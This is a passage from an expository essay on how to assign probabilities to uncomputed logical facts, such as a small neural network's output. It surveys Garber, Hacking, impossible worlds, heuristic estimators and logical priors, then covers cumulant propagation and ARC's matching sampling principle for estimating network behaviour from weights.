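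That describes how people behave, but it gives little guidance on how they should change their other credences. Garber considers a model in which someone who learns that a hypothesis h implies e raises P(e | h), the credence in e given h, to 1 and then makes their other credences as coherent as they can. Suppose they previously had a credence of 0.5 in h and 0.3 in "h and e". These must now be equal, so they can lower the credence in h to 0.3, raise the credence in "h and e" to 0.5, or move both to 0.6. The discovery could therefore lower their credence in h, leave it unchanged, or raise it, and the model doesn't determine which.

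Garber also objects that this model makes coherence merely a distant goal. The theorems of probability would apply to a person's credences only at the end of inquiry, when nothing is left to work out.

### Coherence as an ideal

Many philosophers are content to treat coherence as an ideal that real people fall short of to varying degrees. On their view, it describes a reasoner with unlimited time and memory, much as some parts of physics describe surfaces without friction. There is a good argument that such a reasoner would be omniscient about logic but not about the weather. It would never run short of time or memory for calculation, so it would have no reason to leave a useful calculation undone, but it would still need instruments to observe the weather.

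The ideal gives almost no help to anyone who falls short of it. A developer with a credence of 0.02 that an agent will delete a database knows that the ideal credence is either 0 or 1. If a deletion would cost $10 million, rounding 0.02 down to 0 would reduce the most the developer is willing to spend on preventing it from $200,000 to nothing, even though the developer has learned nothing about the agent.

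The developer would not necessarily have become coherent either, because a credence of 0 is coherent only if the agent leaves the database alone, and the developer can't find that out without doing the computation. Guessing at the ideal is even worse for a reader whose credence in "f(1, 1) = 0" is one half. Keeping that credence guarantees a squared penalty of 0.25, while picking 0 or 1 by coin toss gives an expected penalty of 0.5, because the guess is completely wrong half the time.

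Requiring a reasoner to approach coherence over time is not enough either. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a reasoner could be coherent in the limit and still be 100% confident both that a program returns 0 on some input and that it returns 1, until the program is run. They therefore list approximate coherence at finite times as a separate requirement. A limited reasoner should notice that the two claims exclude each other long before knowing which is true.

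### Counting only the worlds a person has left open

Ian Hacking proposed keeping the argument about bets but changing the worlds it refers to. A world is open for a person if neither their observations nor their reasoning has ruled it out. The person's credences are unreasonable if their bets would lose in every world open for them. They then have to give a logical truth a credence of 1 only if they have worked out that it is logically true.

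For the small network with input (1, 1), let H be the statement "the first hidden unit is larger than the second" and Z the statement "the output is 0". The requirement becomes stricter as the reader works through the calculation.

| What the reader has worked out | Combinations still open | Reasonable credences |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | All four | Any credences in H and Z |
| The output is 0 exactly when H is false | H true and Z false; H false and Z true | Any pair that adds up to 1 |
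| The hidden units are 1 and 1.4 | H false and Z true | 0 in H and 1 in Z |

A reader who assigns a credence of 0.7 to each statement makes no mistake at first. But once they notice that, because of how the last rectifier works, exactly one of the statements is true, keeping those credences would lead them to pay almost $1.40 for two tickets, only one of which pays $1.

This also suggests how to revise credences after a piece of reasoning. Suppose the reader starts with 0.1 on both statements being true, 0.3 on H alone, 0.4 on Z alone and 0.2 on neither. The credence in Z is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. When the reader notices how the rectifier works, they rule out "both" and "neither", and rescaling the rest gives Z a credence of 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. The reader excludes some combinations and keeps the others in proportion, just as they would after looking at a coin, and doesn't need a prior credence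 in any sentence about rectifiers.

The approach seems too lenient, because someone who never thinks about the network never rules anything out, so none of their credences about it can be unreasonable. Hacking replied using Good's theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 that f(2, 0) exceeds 0.5 and can buy the $1 ticket for $0.50. Their expected gain is zero if they decide without calculating, but 0.5 × $0.50 = $0.25 if they calculate first, because they will then buy only a winning ticket. They are open to criticism if they skip the calculation when it would take less than 25 cents' worth of effort. In Savage's example, by contrast, the bettor may be right not to calculate the digit.

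The reply works only if the person's starting credence is sensible. Someone who starts with a credence of 0 that f(2, 0) exceeds 0.5 expects to gain nothing by calculating f(2, 0) before deciding whether to buy the ticket, so Good's theorem gives them no reason to calculate it. Hacking's rule permits that credence for anyone who hasn't yet done the calculation.

In 2004, Haim Gaifman proposed tying the requirement to a person's abilities. Credences would have to respect only the logical relations within a limited stock of sentences that the person can work with. This is a stricter standard for people who neglect to reason, since it also covers easy inferences they could have made but didn't. Jens Christian Bjerring and Mattias Skipper raise a related objection, that Hacking's account doesn't capture what ordinary people can and can't infer with the resources they have.

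Circuits show how hard it is to set a limit on what a person can infer. Inferring that c is true from "c is true exactly when a and b are" and the truth of a and b is about as easy as an inference gets. If a reasonable person must accept the result of every such step, then after half a billion steps they are certain of the network's output. Limiting the number of steps, or the sentences the person considers, stops the chain. But a person allowed 1,000 steps must then be certain of a bit that takes 1,000 steps to compute, while they may have almost any credence about one that takes 1,001.

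### Treating "A implies B" as a single letter

Garber came to the problem from the history of science. In 1915 Einstein supported his new theory of gravity by showing that it explained an irregularity in the orbit of Mercury, which astronomers had known about for more than half a century. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that this makes no sense on the standard account. When a coherent person learns evidence e, their credence in a theory T changes to

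P(T | e) = P(T) × P(e | T) / P(e).

If evidence e is already known, P(e) and P(e | T) are both 1, so conditioning on e doesn't change the credence in a theory T. Yet general relativity's explanation of Mercury's known orbit was a reason to be more confident in the theory. Garber argues that people learned a logical fact, namely that the theory implied the orbit. A coherent reasoner would have known this as soon as anyone wrote down the theory, so a theory of learning that leaves out logical discoveries also fails to describe some of how people learn about the physical world. Good's evolving probabilities don't help, at least in the form Garber considers, because P(e | T) is already 1 and so can't rise.

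His solution rests on a modest view of probability theory, which he compares to a hand-held calculator for one problem at a time rather than the mind of a robot scientist that can express everything. The user enters only the statements that matter to the problem and treats each as a single letter, without internal structure. "A implies B" can be one of those letters. Since the calculator has no information about what the letter means, a credence of 0.4 in it is coherent.

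Garber requires anyone who is certain of both A and "A implies B" to be certain of B, so that the letter standing for "A implies B" behaves like an implication. He proves that even with this condition, every such letter can have a credence strictly between 0 and 1, except where A is a tautology and B a contradiction. In his numerical example, a person is certain of e and has a credence of 0.4 in h, 0.4 in "h implies e", and 0.3 in both being true. When they discover that h implies e, their credence in h rises from 0.4 to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Logical discoveries now change credences by the same rule as empirical ones, and the result is always a single number.

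For the six-weight network, the letter A could stand for "these formulas with the input (1, 1)" and the letter B for "the output is 0". A reader who is certain of A can have a credence of 0.5 in each of "A implies B" and "A implies not-B". Garber's condition then makes their credence in B exactly 0.5, which is the value they wanted at first glance.

The difficulty comes when the reader starts to calculate. They need more letters to record that the second hidden unit is 1.4, and eventually they need one for every wire. If they also enter the gate equations, B follows from A by truth tables alone. Garber's agents must still be certain of every tautology in their small language, so the reader has to be certain of B, but they may have a credence of 0.5 in the letter "A implies B". Garber defends this by distinguishing a statement's truth from its validity. A person can be certain that "if A then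 B" is true but unsure whether it is true as a matter of logic. For a network, this reverses the reader's actual ignorance, because it makes them certain of the output and unsure only whether the formulas guarantee it.

Garber didn't think this case mattered much, because he expected the interesting implications in science to need a richer logic than truth tables. He was surely right about theories of gravity, but for a network with a fixed number of bits per weight, implication by truth tables relates the weights to the output. His method can still represent a reader who adds letters and the links between them one at a time as they discover them. The reader then has to decide outside the theory how much of the network to leave out, and the result is hard to tell apart from Hacking's.

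### Worlds where the arithmetic comes out wrong

Hacking's open worlds include some that could not exist, such as one where the three formulas hold, the input is (1, 1) and the output is 0.4. Several philosophers, including Hintikka in his later work, accept such impossible worlds and use them to model what people believe. As in ordinary probability, a person's credence in a statement is the total credence they give to the worlds where it is true, but some of those worlds are now impossible. Someone with a credence of one half in "f(1, 1) = 0" gives the other half to worlds where the output is something else.

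Anyone who admits impossible worlds has to decide which ones to admit. With no restriction, there are worlds where the output is both 0 and 0.4, and worlds where "A and B" is true and A is false. Any credences would then be acceptable, including 0.9 in each of two outputs the person knows are incompatible.

We can't exclude the obviously impossible worlds and keep the subtly impossible ones, because every world where f(1, 1) has the wrong value contains an obvious error. If the output is 0.4, at least one simple sum must be wrong. Perhaps 0.6 + 0.8 is 0.6 in that world, or both hidden units are correct and 1 − 1.4 is 0.4. Likewise, in a large network, a world with the wrong output must contain at least one gate whose output doesn't match its inputs. If we exclude every world with such an error, only possible worlds are left, and we are back to requiring logical omniscience.

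A person misses an error of this kind only because they haven't looked at the place where it occurs. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo make attention central to their account for roughly this reason. They represent one person by a family of credence functions, each of which guides the person's choices in particular conditions. As the person's attention shifts, new batches of obvious logical information become available to them. The person can also choose what to think about next by its expected benefit, as they would any other action. The account builds on Stalnaker's idea of a divided mind, but it better describes a reader who has all three formulas on one page. That reader attends first to one hidden unit, then to the other, then to the difference, and becomes certain at the end.

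Elga and Rayo's theory gives a fuller account than Hacking's of when a person should keep thinking. It still needs a notion of what is obvious, which presumably varies from person to person, and it doesn't determine the person's initial credence. Under the theory, a developer who has not yet run the agent could start with a credence of either 0.02 or 0.98 that it will delete the database. Garrabrant and colleagues make the same complaint about proposals that suspend the inequality P(A) ≤ P(B) until someone has proved that A implies B, because these proposals don't determine what the probabilities should be before the proof.

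## Choosing a probability before computing the answer

Consistency barely constrains the probability a person first assigns to an output they haven't computed, so they need another basis for choosing one number over another. The six-weight network is small enough to show what that basis could be.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent draws from a standard Gaussian. A reader can narrow down how often the output y is positive by reasoning, without running the network on any input.

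### Three estimates without a run

The output is positive exactly when the first hidden unit is larger than the second. Before the rectifier, these units are the weighted sums

u = x₁ and v = 0.6·x₁ + 0.8·x₂.

Both are standard Gaussians, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. A reader who has noticed only this has no reason to expect either to be larger more often, so they estimate a probability of 0.5.

That estimate does not account for ties. When u and v are both negative, the rectifier sets both to 0, and the output is also 0. If the reader treats u and v as independent, this happens ½ × ½ = ¼ of the time. By symmetry, each unit is larger in half of the remaining cases, so the estimate drops to 0.375.

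But u and v both contain x₁. Their correlation is 0.6, which makes them negative together more often than a quarter of the time. For two standard Gaussians with correlation ρ, the probability that both are negative is

¼ + arcsin(ρ)/(2π),

or 0.352 when ρ is 0.6. Half of what remains is 0.324, which is the exact answer to three decimals. We can check it with a little geometry. The output is positive when x₁ is positive and x₂ is less than half of x₁, which describes a wedge of the plane with an angle of 116.6 degrees. The point (x₁, x₂) is equally likely to lie in any direction, and 116.6/360 is 0.324.

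This frequency can also supply a credence about a single input. Someone who knows that the input is (1, 1) but has no time to compute the output could treat the input as typical. Their credence that the output is 0 would then be 1 − 0.324 = 0.676, which is better supported than a first-glance credence of one half.

Symmetry is easy to misuse, however. Counting three cases (the first unit is larger, the second is larger, or they tie) and giving each a probability of ⅓ ignores the weights. The result is closer to 0.324 than 0.375 is, but only by luck. If the second hidden unit were ReLU(−x₁), the output would be positive half the time, but the count would still give ⅓.

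### The presumption of independence

The step from 0.5 to 0.375 used a rule that Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, take as the basis of a whole style of reasoning. Someone who has estimates of P(A) and P(B) but knows nothing about how A and B are related should estimate

P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B),

and revise this if a relation comes to light. The heuristic arguments they study are deductions in which this presumption is the only step that can fail. They don't claim to have invented the rule, which the mathematician Terence Tao had stated in nearly the same form in 2012.

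Number theorists have long assigned probabilities to statements they haven't proved. A random number up to N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N. Treating the primality of x and x + 2 as independent gives an estimate of about N/(ln N)² pairs of such "twin primes" up to N. This estimate grows without limit, so the argument gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many twin primes, though nobody has proved it. But the two aren't independent. When x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, and therefore twice as likely to be prime as a random number. Divisibility by larger primes partly offsets this, and the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%.

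The same argument also gives a probability of 1 that infinitely many pairs x and x + 1 are both prime. In fact, 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues conclude that these probabilities reflect only the uncertainty due to chance and leave out the possibility that someone will notice an overlooked relation. The estimate of 0.375 also left out the correlation between u and v. A developer who relies on such an estimate needs to judge separately how likely they are to have missed something.

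Fermat's last theorem illustrates how an estimate can change as arguments accumulate. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Christiano and colleagues estimate the probability that a solution exists for n = 4, pretending not to know the answer.

| Argument added | Estimate for n = 4 |
|---|---|
| Independence alone | 2.8% |
| A check finds no solution with b ≤ a = 6 | 2.3% |
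| If a and b share a factor, dividing it out gives a smaller solution | 1.4% |
| Sums a⁴ + b⁴ and fourth powers both cluster at the low end of the range | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers leave a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5 | 2.2% |

Each of these considerations is sound, yet the last two move the estimate away from the truth. The estimate changes far more for n = 3. Assuming independence gives a probability of 1 that solutions exist, with about three expected up to a million. A search of that range finds none, an outcome with a probability of about 5% under the heuristic. Closer analysis then shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one. Since there are no small solutions, the probability drops from 1 to 0.

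A sound argument can mislead a reader of the small network in the same way. Suppose the input is (1, 1) and the reader starts with a credence of 0.375 that the output is positive. They then work out that the first hidden unit is 1, so the output is positive if v is below 1. If they treat v as an independent standard Gaussian, their credence rises to 0.84. Allowing for the correlation lowers it only to 0.69. But the second hidden unit is 1.4, so the output is 0. Christiano and colleagues expect valid arguments to sometimes mislead even an ideal reasoner, and add that someone who picks arguments to mislead will usually succeed.

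"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" proposes a program called a heuristic estimator, which would take a statement and any set of arguments about it and return a best guess. A proof checker gives no verdict until it receives a complete proof, but an estimator would return a number even before it received any arguments. Its estimates should add up as expected values do, agree with any proof it is given, and stay the same when someone supplies an irrelevant argument.

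Even these modest requirements exclude some natural rules, such as estimating every quantity by the midpoint of the range proved for it. In the small network, u and v have four possible combinations of signs. A reader who has proved only that each combination's frequency lies between 0 and 1 would estimate ½ for each, although the four frequencies must add up to 1. Relevance is also hard to define. The correlation of 0.6 makes no difference to a reader who hasn't noticed the ties, because symmetry gives 0.5 whatever the correlation is.

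Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all the properties they wanted. They proposed circuits as a test case, which is relevant to neural networks because a computer runs a network as a circuit. One of their example circuits has three random input bits, and its last gate outputs 1 if exactly one of two AND gates outputs 1. If we treat the inputs of every gate as independent, each AND gate has a probability of ⅜ of outputting 1, and the last gate has a probability of 2 × ⅜ × ⅝, or about 0.47. The true probability is 0.25, because the two AND gates share an input and usually output the same value. Tracking such correlations improves the estimate, and cumulant propagation does this for neural networks.

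The case for trusting the presumption rests mostly on its record in mathematics. After sampling Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory, Christiano and colleagues estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the problems. They advise against taking the figure too seriously, because without a formal standard, people can find convenient arguments for wrong conclusions. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) found that few people had tried to formalize the rules for heuristic arguments, although the arguments are common in several fields.

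### Weights as a random draw

The estimate of 0.375 is also the exact answer to a different question. Suppose all someone knows about the weights of the two hidden units is that each unit's pair has length 1, as (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) do, and they treat the directions of the pairs as random. For any particular input other than (0, 0), u and v are then independent, and the output is positive with probability 0.375.

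This is an average over many networks for one input, which physicists call an annealed average. The frequency of 0.324 is an average over inputs for one network, which they call a quenched average. Wu and colleagues estimate quenched averages.

In the class of networks with random directions, the quenched frequency depends only on the angle φ between the two pairs of weights (in radians):

frequency of positive outputs = ¼ + φ/(4π).

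The angle φ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to π, so the frequencies are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.375. In the six-weight network, φ is 0.927 radians, or about 53 degrees, and the formula gives a frequency of 0.324.

The annealed average is therefore a good forecast for someone who knows the network's class but hasn't looked at its weights. It is the same for every network in the class, so it is only a prior for any one of them. Someone who then measures the angle should use the quenched value instead.

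For some questions the annealed average is no help. Wu and colleagues draw every weight of their wide networks from a Gaussian with mean 0. Reversing the signs of the last layer's weights gives an equally likely network with the opposite output, so for any input the average output over all such networks is 0. But one particular network's average over inputs is usually not 0, because its rectified hidden units have positive means, and the last layer's weighted sum of those means is usually not 0. Always estimating 0 would therefore give an error as large as the quantity being estimated.

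Wu and colleagues also use random weights to score estimators. For each of many random draws of θ, they compute an estimate from that θ and compare it with the true average for the same θ. They then average the squared error over the draws. An estimator with a good score does well on typical random networks but may still make a large error on an unusual one.

A reference class can also consist of networks that people have trained. The engineers' credence of 0.2 that their network misbehaves on type B inputs came from experience with similar networks. One standard for good reasoning that Garrabrant and colleagues list is that a reasoner with no knowledge bearing on a claim should give it a probability equal to the rate at which similar claims are true. They would give a probability of about 10% to a remote digit of π being a 7. This standard suits digits well if nobody can efficiently tell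 in advance which ones will be 7s, but it is much less clear which networks count as similar.

### A prior over every sentence

A theorist could try to avoid choosing a new class for each question by giving a probability to every sentence of a formal language at once. *Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) explains why it fails to code accepted sentences as strings of bits and predict further bits with a general-purpose prior over strings. Such a prior contains no information about what the bits mean, so it still gives some probability to the negation of a sentence the theorist has already accepted.

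His own prior builds the logic in. Jeremy Hahn describes it as a simple procedure:

1. Draw a sentence at random, with a probability proportional to 2 to the power of minus its length, so that each extra bit halves its chance.
2. Keep drawing, but leave out any sentence that contradicts the earlier ones or follows from them.
3. Stop if no sentences are left, which may never happen.

A statement's probability is the chance that the sentences drawn eventually imply it. These probabilities are coherent because each run of the procedure assigns truth and falsehood consistently, and the prior averages over runs.

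Like any coherent prior, this one gives "f(1, 1) = 0" a probability of 1 if it starts from the axioms of arithmetic and the three formulas. Only an approximation that hasn't yet found the contradiction in the wrong answer can give an intermediate value. If such an approximation has done no arithmetic, and writing "not" takes one extra bit, it is twice as likely to draw "f(1, 1) = 0" as the negation. This gives a credence of ⅔ if we ignore all other sentences. The false sentence "f(2, 0) = 0" also gets ⅔, because at this stage the credence depends only on the notation.

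No algorithm can compute the exact prior, because none can decide for every sentence whether it contradicts the earlier ones. Demski and Garrabrant trace this difficulty to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which implies that no computable distribution is consistent with a sufficiently rich theory. The difficulty comes from sentences about all whole numbers, which the prior also has to cover. Sentences about a single forward pass don't cause it, since a finite calculation can check them. However, Demski shows that his prior can be approximated.

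Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, ask for something stronger, a prior that can learn general laws from their instances. Suppose a reasoner sees the small network's outputs but not its formulas. Let U be the law "f(n, n) = 0 for every whole number n", and let Uₙ state only that the first n cases hold. Since U implies Uₙ,

P(U | Uₙ) = P(U)/P(Uₙ).

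If P(U) is 0.1 and P(Uₙ) falls toward 0.1 as n grows, the credence in U rises toward 1. If P(Uₙ) levels off at 0.2 instead, the credence in U can never exceed 0.5. And if P(U) is 0, no number of cases will raise it. A reasoner can therefore learn laws only if its prior makes P(Uₙ) fall all the way to P(U) (the Gaifman condition) and gives every law that could hold a positive probability (the Cournot condition). With a technical restriction on what "could hold" means, Hutter and colleagues prove that the two conditions are necessary and sufficient, and that priors satisfying both exist.

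The Gaifman condition requires a coherent reasoner who knows the formulas and arithmetic to be certain of U if U is true, because that reasoner is already certain of every Uₙ. The same holds for any true law whose cases can be checked by calculation, even if the law can't be proved from the reasoner's axioms. Garrabrant and colleagues object that the prior of Hutter and colleagues has no computable approximation, and credit this result to Sawin and Demski (2013).

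One could instead use a computable prior that is inconsistent with some theorems, and condition on each theorem as someone proves it. Demski and Garrabrant warn that credences then swing wildly instead of settling down, because no hypothesis in such a prior is entirely correct. For example, suppose the hypotheses have credences of 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and so on, and alternately imply that an agent will delete a database and that it won't. The credence in a deletion is at first 0.91. A theorem that refutes the first hypothesis lowers it to 0.09, and another that refutes the second raises it back to 0.91, even if neither theorem has anything to do with databases.

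Drawing sentences one at a time can also mishandle a relevant theorem. Suppose someone has proved that a network's output is positive for exactly one of three inputs, and nothing distinguishes the inputs. A credence of ⅓ for each seems right. But if the procedure starts from this theorem and happens to settle the first input by a fair coin toss, then the second, it assigns credences of ½, ¼ and ¼.

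*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes an attempt by Demski and others to sample programs that list sentences, instead of sampling the sentences themselves. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argues that this version lacks the properties one might hope for when it has to learn from observations, but the argument is a proof sketch with an acknowledged gap. Christiano and colleagues object more basically that a reasoner built on formal theories of this type would not become more confident in the twin prime conjecture when it noticed the heuristic argument for it. At best, they say, it would learn to trust such arguments after seeing many of them give accurate predictions.

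### Which class trained weights belong to

Developers who want an initial probability for a large network are therefore likely to use a reference class. Training makes the class hard to choose because it adjusts the weights until the network performs well, so the trained network is not a typical draw from the distribution used to initialize the weights.

A reader's credence that the small network outputs 0 on (1, 1) can depend on which class of inputs the reader considers. The network outputs 0 for 67.6% of all Gaussian inputs, 70.5% of inputs whose two numbers are both positive, and 100% of inputs whose two numbers are equal. All three classes contain (1, 1), so a reader could defend any of these percentages as a credence.

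A network belongs to many classes, and each can give a different estimate of how often its output is positive. Averaging over all directions of the weights gives 0.375, and averaging over pairs of weights at an angle of 53 degrees gives 0.324. A class containing the six-weight network and 99 others whose outputs are always positive gives more than 0.99. The narrowest class contains only the network itself, so its average is correct, but finding that average requires the calculation the reader was trying to avoid.

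When an insurer estimates the risk of a fire, a narrower class of houses is more relevant but has fewer past fires to count. Someone who has a network's weights is limited by computation rather than data, so choosing a class means choosing which facts about the weights to compute first.

One reply to the problem of training is to condition on the selection. Suppose a trainer counts any positive output as misbehavior and draws networks with random directions until one behaves well on (1, 1), which happens in 62.5% of draws. Before the selection, the probability that a network misbehaves on the opposite input, (−1, −1), was 0.375. Any network that misbehaves on (−1, −1) has a positive u there and a negative u on (1, 1), so it passes the trainer's test. Because the test removes none of these networks, the probability that the selected network misbehaves on (−1, −1) rises to 0.375/0.625 = 0.6.

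A reader who ignored the selection would have used 0.375, and one who took good behavior on one input as evidence of good behavior on others would have used an even lower number. The six-weight network outputs 0 for both inputs, so conditioning on the test moves the estimate away from the truth in this case, but 0.6 is correct over all the networks the trainer might have kept.

Real training is more complicated than throwing away random draws, and nobody can write down the distribution of weights it produces. Winer still hopes to describe some other distribution from which a very unusual set of weights would be a typical draw. His example is AlphaZero, a network that learned board games without a training set. A short program containing the rules and the learning algorithm, together with a random seed, determines all of its weights. But running that program means repeating the training, so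 he suggests adding longer programs that run faster. ARC also plans to record new structure as it enters the weights during training, partly because it expects any striking behavior to have a structural reason (its no-coincidence principle).

The reply works only with some limit on what a person may condition on. Christiano and colleagues point out that anyone who may prove any property of the primes, and then treat them as a random set with that property, can reach whatever conclusion they like. The class with 99 irrelevant networks is an example of the same problem for neural networks. Tao's more advanced heuristic is to treat events as independent given whatever causes the correlation between them. This favors facts such as the angle between the weights over arbitrary groupings, but applying it still takes judgment. Winer concedes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial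 problem of this type, and says that continued failure to find good small examples "will be a huge red flag".

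## Estimating behavior from the weights without running the network

To improve on an estimate from any reference class, a developer has to compute facts about the actual weights. In the small network, the useful fact was the angle between two pairs of weights. A network with millions of weights has too many such facts for anyone to select the relevant ones by hand, so an estimator needs a routine for deciding what to compute.

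Cumulant propagation estimates a network's behavior from its weights without running the network on any particular input. Christiano and colleagues introduced it in the same 2022 paper as their heuristic estimators. It carries a summary of how the activations vary over all the inputs from layer to layer, whereas a forward pass carries the activations for a single input.

The summary consists of cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. For two quantities X and Y,

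E[XY] = κ(X)·κ(Y) + κ(X, Y),

where κ(X) is the mean of X and κ(X, Y) is the covariance. For a product of three or more quantities, the formula adds up one term for each way of dividing them into groups. A third-order cumulant is whatever part of E[XYZ] the means and covariances don't account for. All cumulants above the second order are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution is from being one.

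### The small network, layer by layer

One quantity to estimate is the mean of y in the six-weight network when x₁ and x₂ are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1.

The first step multiplies the inputs by the weights, which gives u = x₁ and v = 0.6·x₁ + 0.8·x₂. This step is exact. If a list of quantities has means μ and covariance matrix Σ, multiplying it by a weight matrix W gives means Wμ and covariance matrix WΣWᵀ, and higher cumulants follow a similar rule. Here u and v have means of 0, variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.6.

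Next comes the rectifier. A rectified standard Gaussian has a mean of 1/√(2π), or 0.399, and a variance of 0.341, so these are the values for both h₁ and h₂. Their covariance takes more work. For two standard Gaussians with correlation ρ, it is the sum of a series,

Cov(h₁, h₂) = c₁²·ρ + c₂²·ρ²/2 + c₃²·ρ³/6 + …

The coefficients c₁, c₂, … are the Hermite coefficients of the rectifier. c₁ is the rectifier's average slope, which is ½ because the slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. c₂ is 0.399 and c₃ is 0. With ρ = 0.6, the first term of the series is 0.150, the second adds 0.029, and the full series sums to 0.180.

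The next weighted sum, h₁ − h₂, has mean 0 and variance 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.180 = 0.322. This step is also exact.

The one remaining step, the last rectifier, requires an approximation because the mean of ReLU(h₁ − h₂) depends on the whole distribution of h₁ − h₂, while the summary contains only its mean and variance. Cumulant propagation treats the distribution as Gaussian. A Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation s has a rectified mean of 0.399·s, and s is √0.322 = 0.568, so the estimate is 0.227.

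An estimator that tracks variances but not covariances applies the presumption of independence to h₁ and h₂. It gets a variance of 0.682 for their difference and an estimate of 0.329. The exact mean, found by integrating over the same wedge of the plane as before, is 0.178.

| Used in the estimate | Mean of y |
|---|---|
| Means and variances of h₁ and h₂ | 0.329 |
| Also the first term of their covariance, 0.150 | 0.246 |
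| Also the rest of their covariance, 0.180 in total | 0.227 |
| Also the fourth cumulant of h₁ − h₂ | 0.206 |
| The exact distribution | 0.178 |

0.227 and 0.178 differ because h₁ − h₂ is not Gaussian. Both hidden units are 0 for 35.2% of inputs, so their difference is exactly 0 for those inputs, whereas a Gaussian almost never takes any one exact value. To have the same variance as a Gaussian with so many zeros, the difference must take large values more often. Its third cumulant is 0 by symmetry, but its fourth is 0.221, and correcting for that closes a little under half of the gap.

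The Gaussian guess is much less accurate for rare outputs than it is on average. The output exceeds 2 for about 0.22% of inputs, but a Gaussian with the same variance predicts 0.02%, about a tenth as many.

### Why width helps

A network with two hidden units is close to a worst case for this method. In a wide network, each weighted sum adds up hundreds of units, which usually brings its distribution closer to a Gaussian. The covariance between two units is also small. Wu and colleagues note that it is typically around 1/√n in a random network of width n, or about 0.06 at width 256. The second term of the covariance series contains the square of this number, so an estimator can drop that term with little loss of accuracy. In the two-unit network, where the covariance was 0.6, dropping the term moved the estimate from 0.227 to 0.246.

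A unit's variance doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, so Wu and colleagues compute variances exactly and use the shortened series only for covariances between different units. They take similar care with higher cumulants in which one unit appears more than once. When they removed this refinement and a related one, the error stopped falling with width and the method was no longer competitive with sampling.

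Their theorems concern networks whose layers all have width n and whose weights are independent Gaussian draws with mean 0 and variance 2/n. Given the weights and a target error ε, the estimator has to estimate the average output with a mean squared error of order ε², where the mean is over draws of the weights. Sampling achieves this with 1/ε² forward passes of about n² multiplications each, so the total number of multiplications is proportional to n²/ε².

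By the first theorem, an estimator that never samples can need as little computation as sampling, up to a constant factor. This holds for a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions, and any ε that shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n. The second theorem adds the condition that ε² is at most of order 1/n², and the computation then drops to n/ε², a factor of n less than sampling needs. Neither theorem strictly covers the rectifier, which isn't a polynomial, but Wu and colleagues believe that more work would extend both to it.

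The estimator becomes more accurate as it tracks cumulants of higher order. Tracking them up to order K gives a squared error proportional to 1/nᴷ and takes computation proportional to nᴷ⁺¹. For K = 2, the squared error is about 1/n² and the computation is equivalent to roughly n forward passes. Sampling with the same amount of computation would reduce the squared error only to about 1/n. From the third order on, the table of cumulants can be written in a compressed form that every step preserves, which reduces the computation by another factor of n.

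Propagation methods become less accurate as networks get deeper. The theorems treat the number of layers L as a constant, but Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, and their measurements roughly fit. Sampling error doesn't grow with depth. Ignoring constants, second-order propagation should beat sampling by a factor of n/L² for the same compute. At width 256, that factor is 16 for 4 layers, 1 for 16 layers and ¼ for 32 layers, so sampling should become the better method somewhere in that range.

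### What the experiments found

Wu and colleagues tested rectifier networks with widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers. They estimated the correct answers from about 17 billion samples per network, far more than any method in the comparison could use. At width 256 with 2 hidden layers, their best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000. With 4 hidden layers, the factor was between 10 and 100. With 8, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. In narrow, deep networks, tracking more cumulants could make the estimate worse.

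These gains are measured in arithmetic operations, not running time. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that in practice the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously tried to optimize them for hardware.

They also tested rare outputs by replacing the last rectifier with a function that is 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is how often the input exceeds 3. Third-order propagation took about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples. For frequencies below 1 in 5,695, a sample of that size does worse on average than guessing zero. Propagation still had a relative error under 30% at frequencies 100 times lower than that, and it remained more accurate than every other method tested until frequencies were nearly 10,000 times lower.

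That seems to conflict with the small network, where the Gaussian estimate was off by a factor of ten in the tail. The difference comes partly from width and partly from the third-order cumulants, which describe some of the asymmetry that a Gaussian omits. However, the result holds for random weights, and the worry about rare catastrophes is about trained networks.

### The matching sampling principle

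ARC thinks that something like this should be possible for every network. The matching sampling principle, from the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), is its conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well as sampling if it has a suitable explanation of the network. A first version runs as follows. For every architecture there is an estimator, and for every set of weights θ there is an explanation π no longer than a constant times the length of θ, such that for every ε the estimator

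1. takes no more time than about 1/ε² forward passes,
2. has a squared error of at most ε² times the variance of the output, which is what sampling would achieve in that time, and
3. is mechanistic.

ARC expects the explanation to be written in a formal language for an algorithm to read, and perhaps to be as long as the network itself. It need not make sense to a person. This differs from most interpretability research, which looks for a partial account that people can follow.

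ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Loosely, a mechanistic estimator deduces the average output from the network's structure, whereas sampling relies on the inference that the average has some explanation, without identifying it. Suppose a rough argument gives an average output of 0 for a network with n-bit inputs, but running the network on 100 inputs gives 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, counting the 100 known outputs as 1 and leaving the estimate for the other inputs at 0, because it has found nothing in the network's structure to suggest that they behave the same way.

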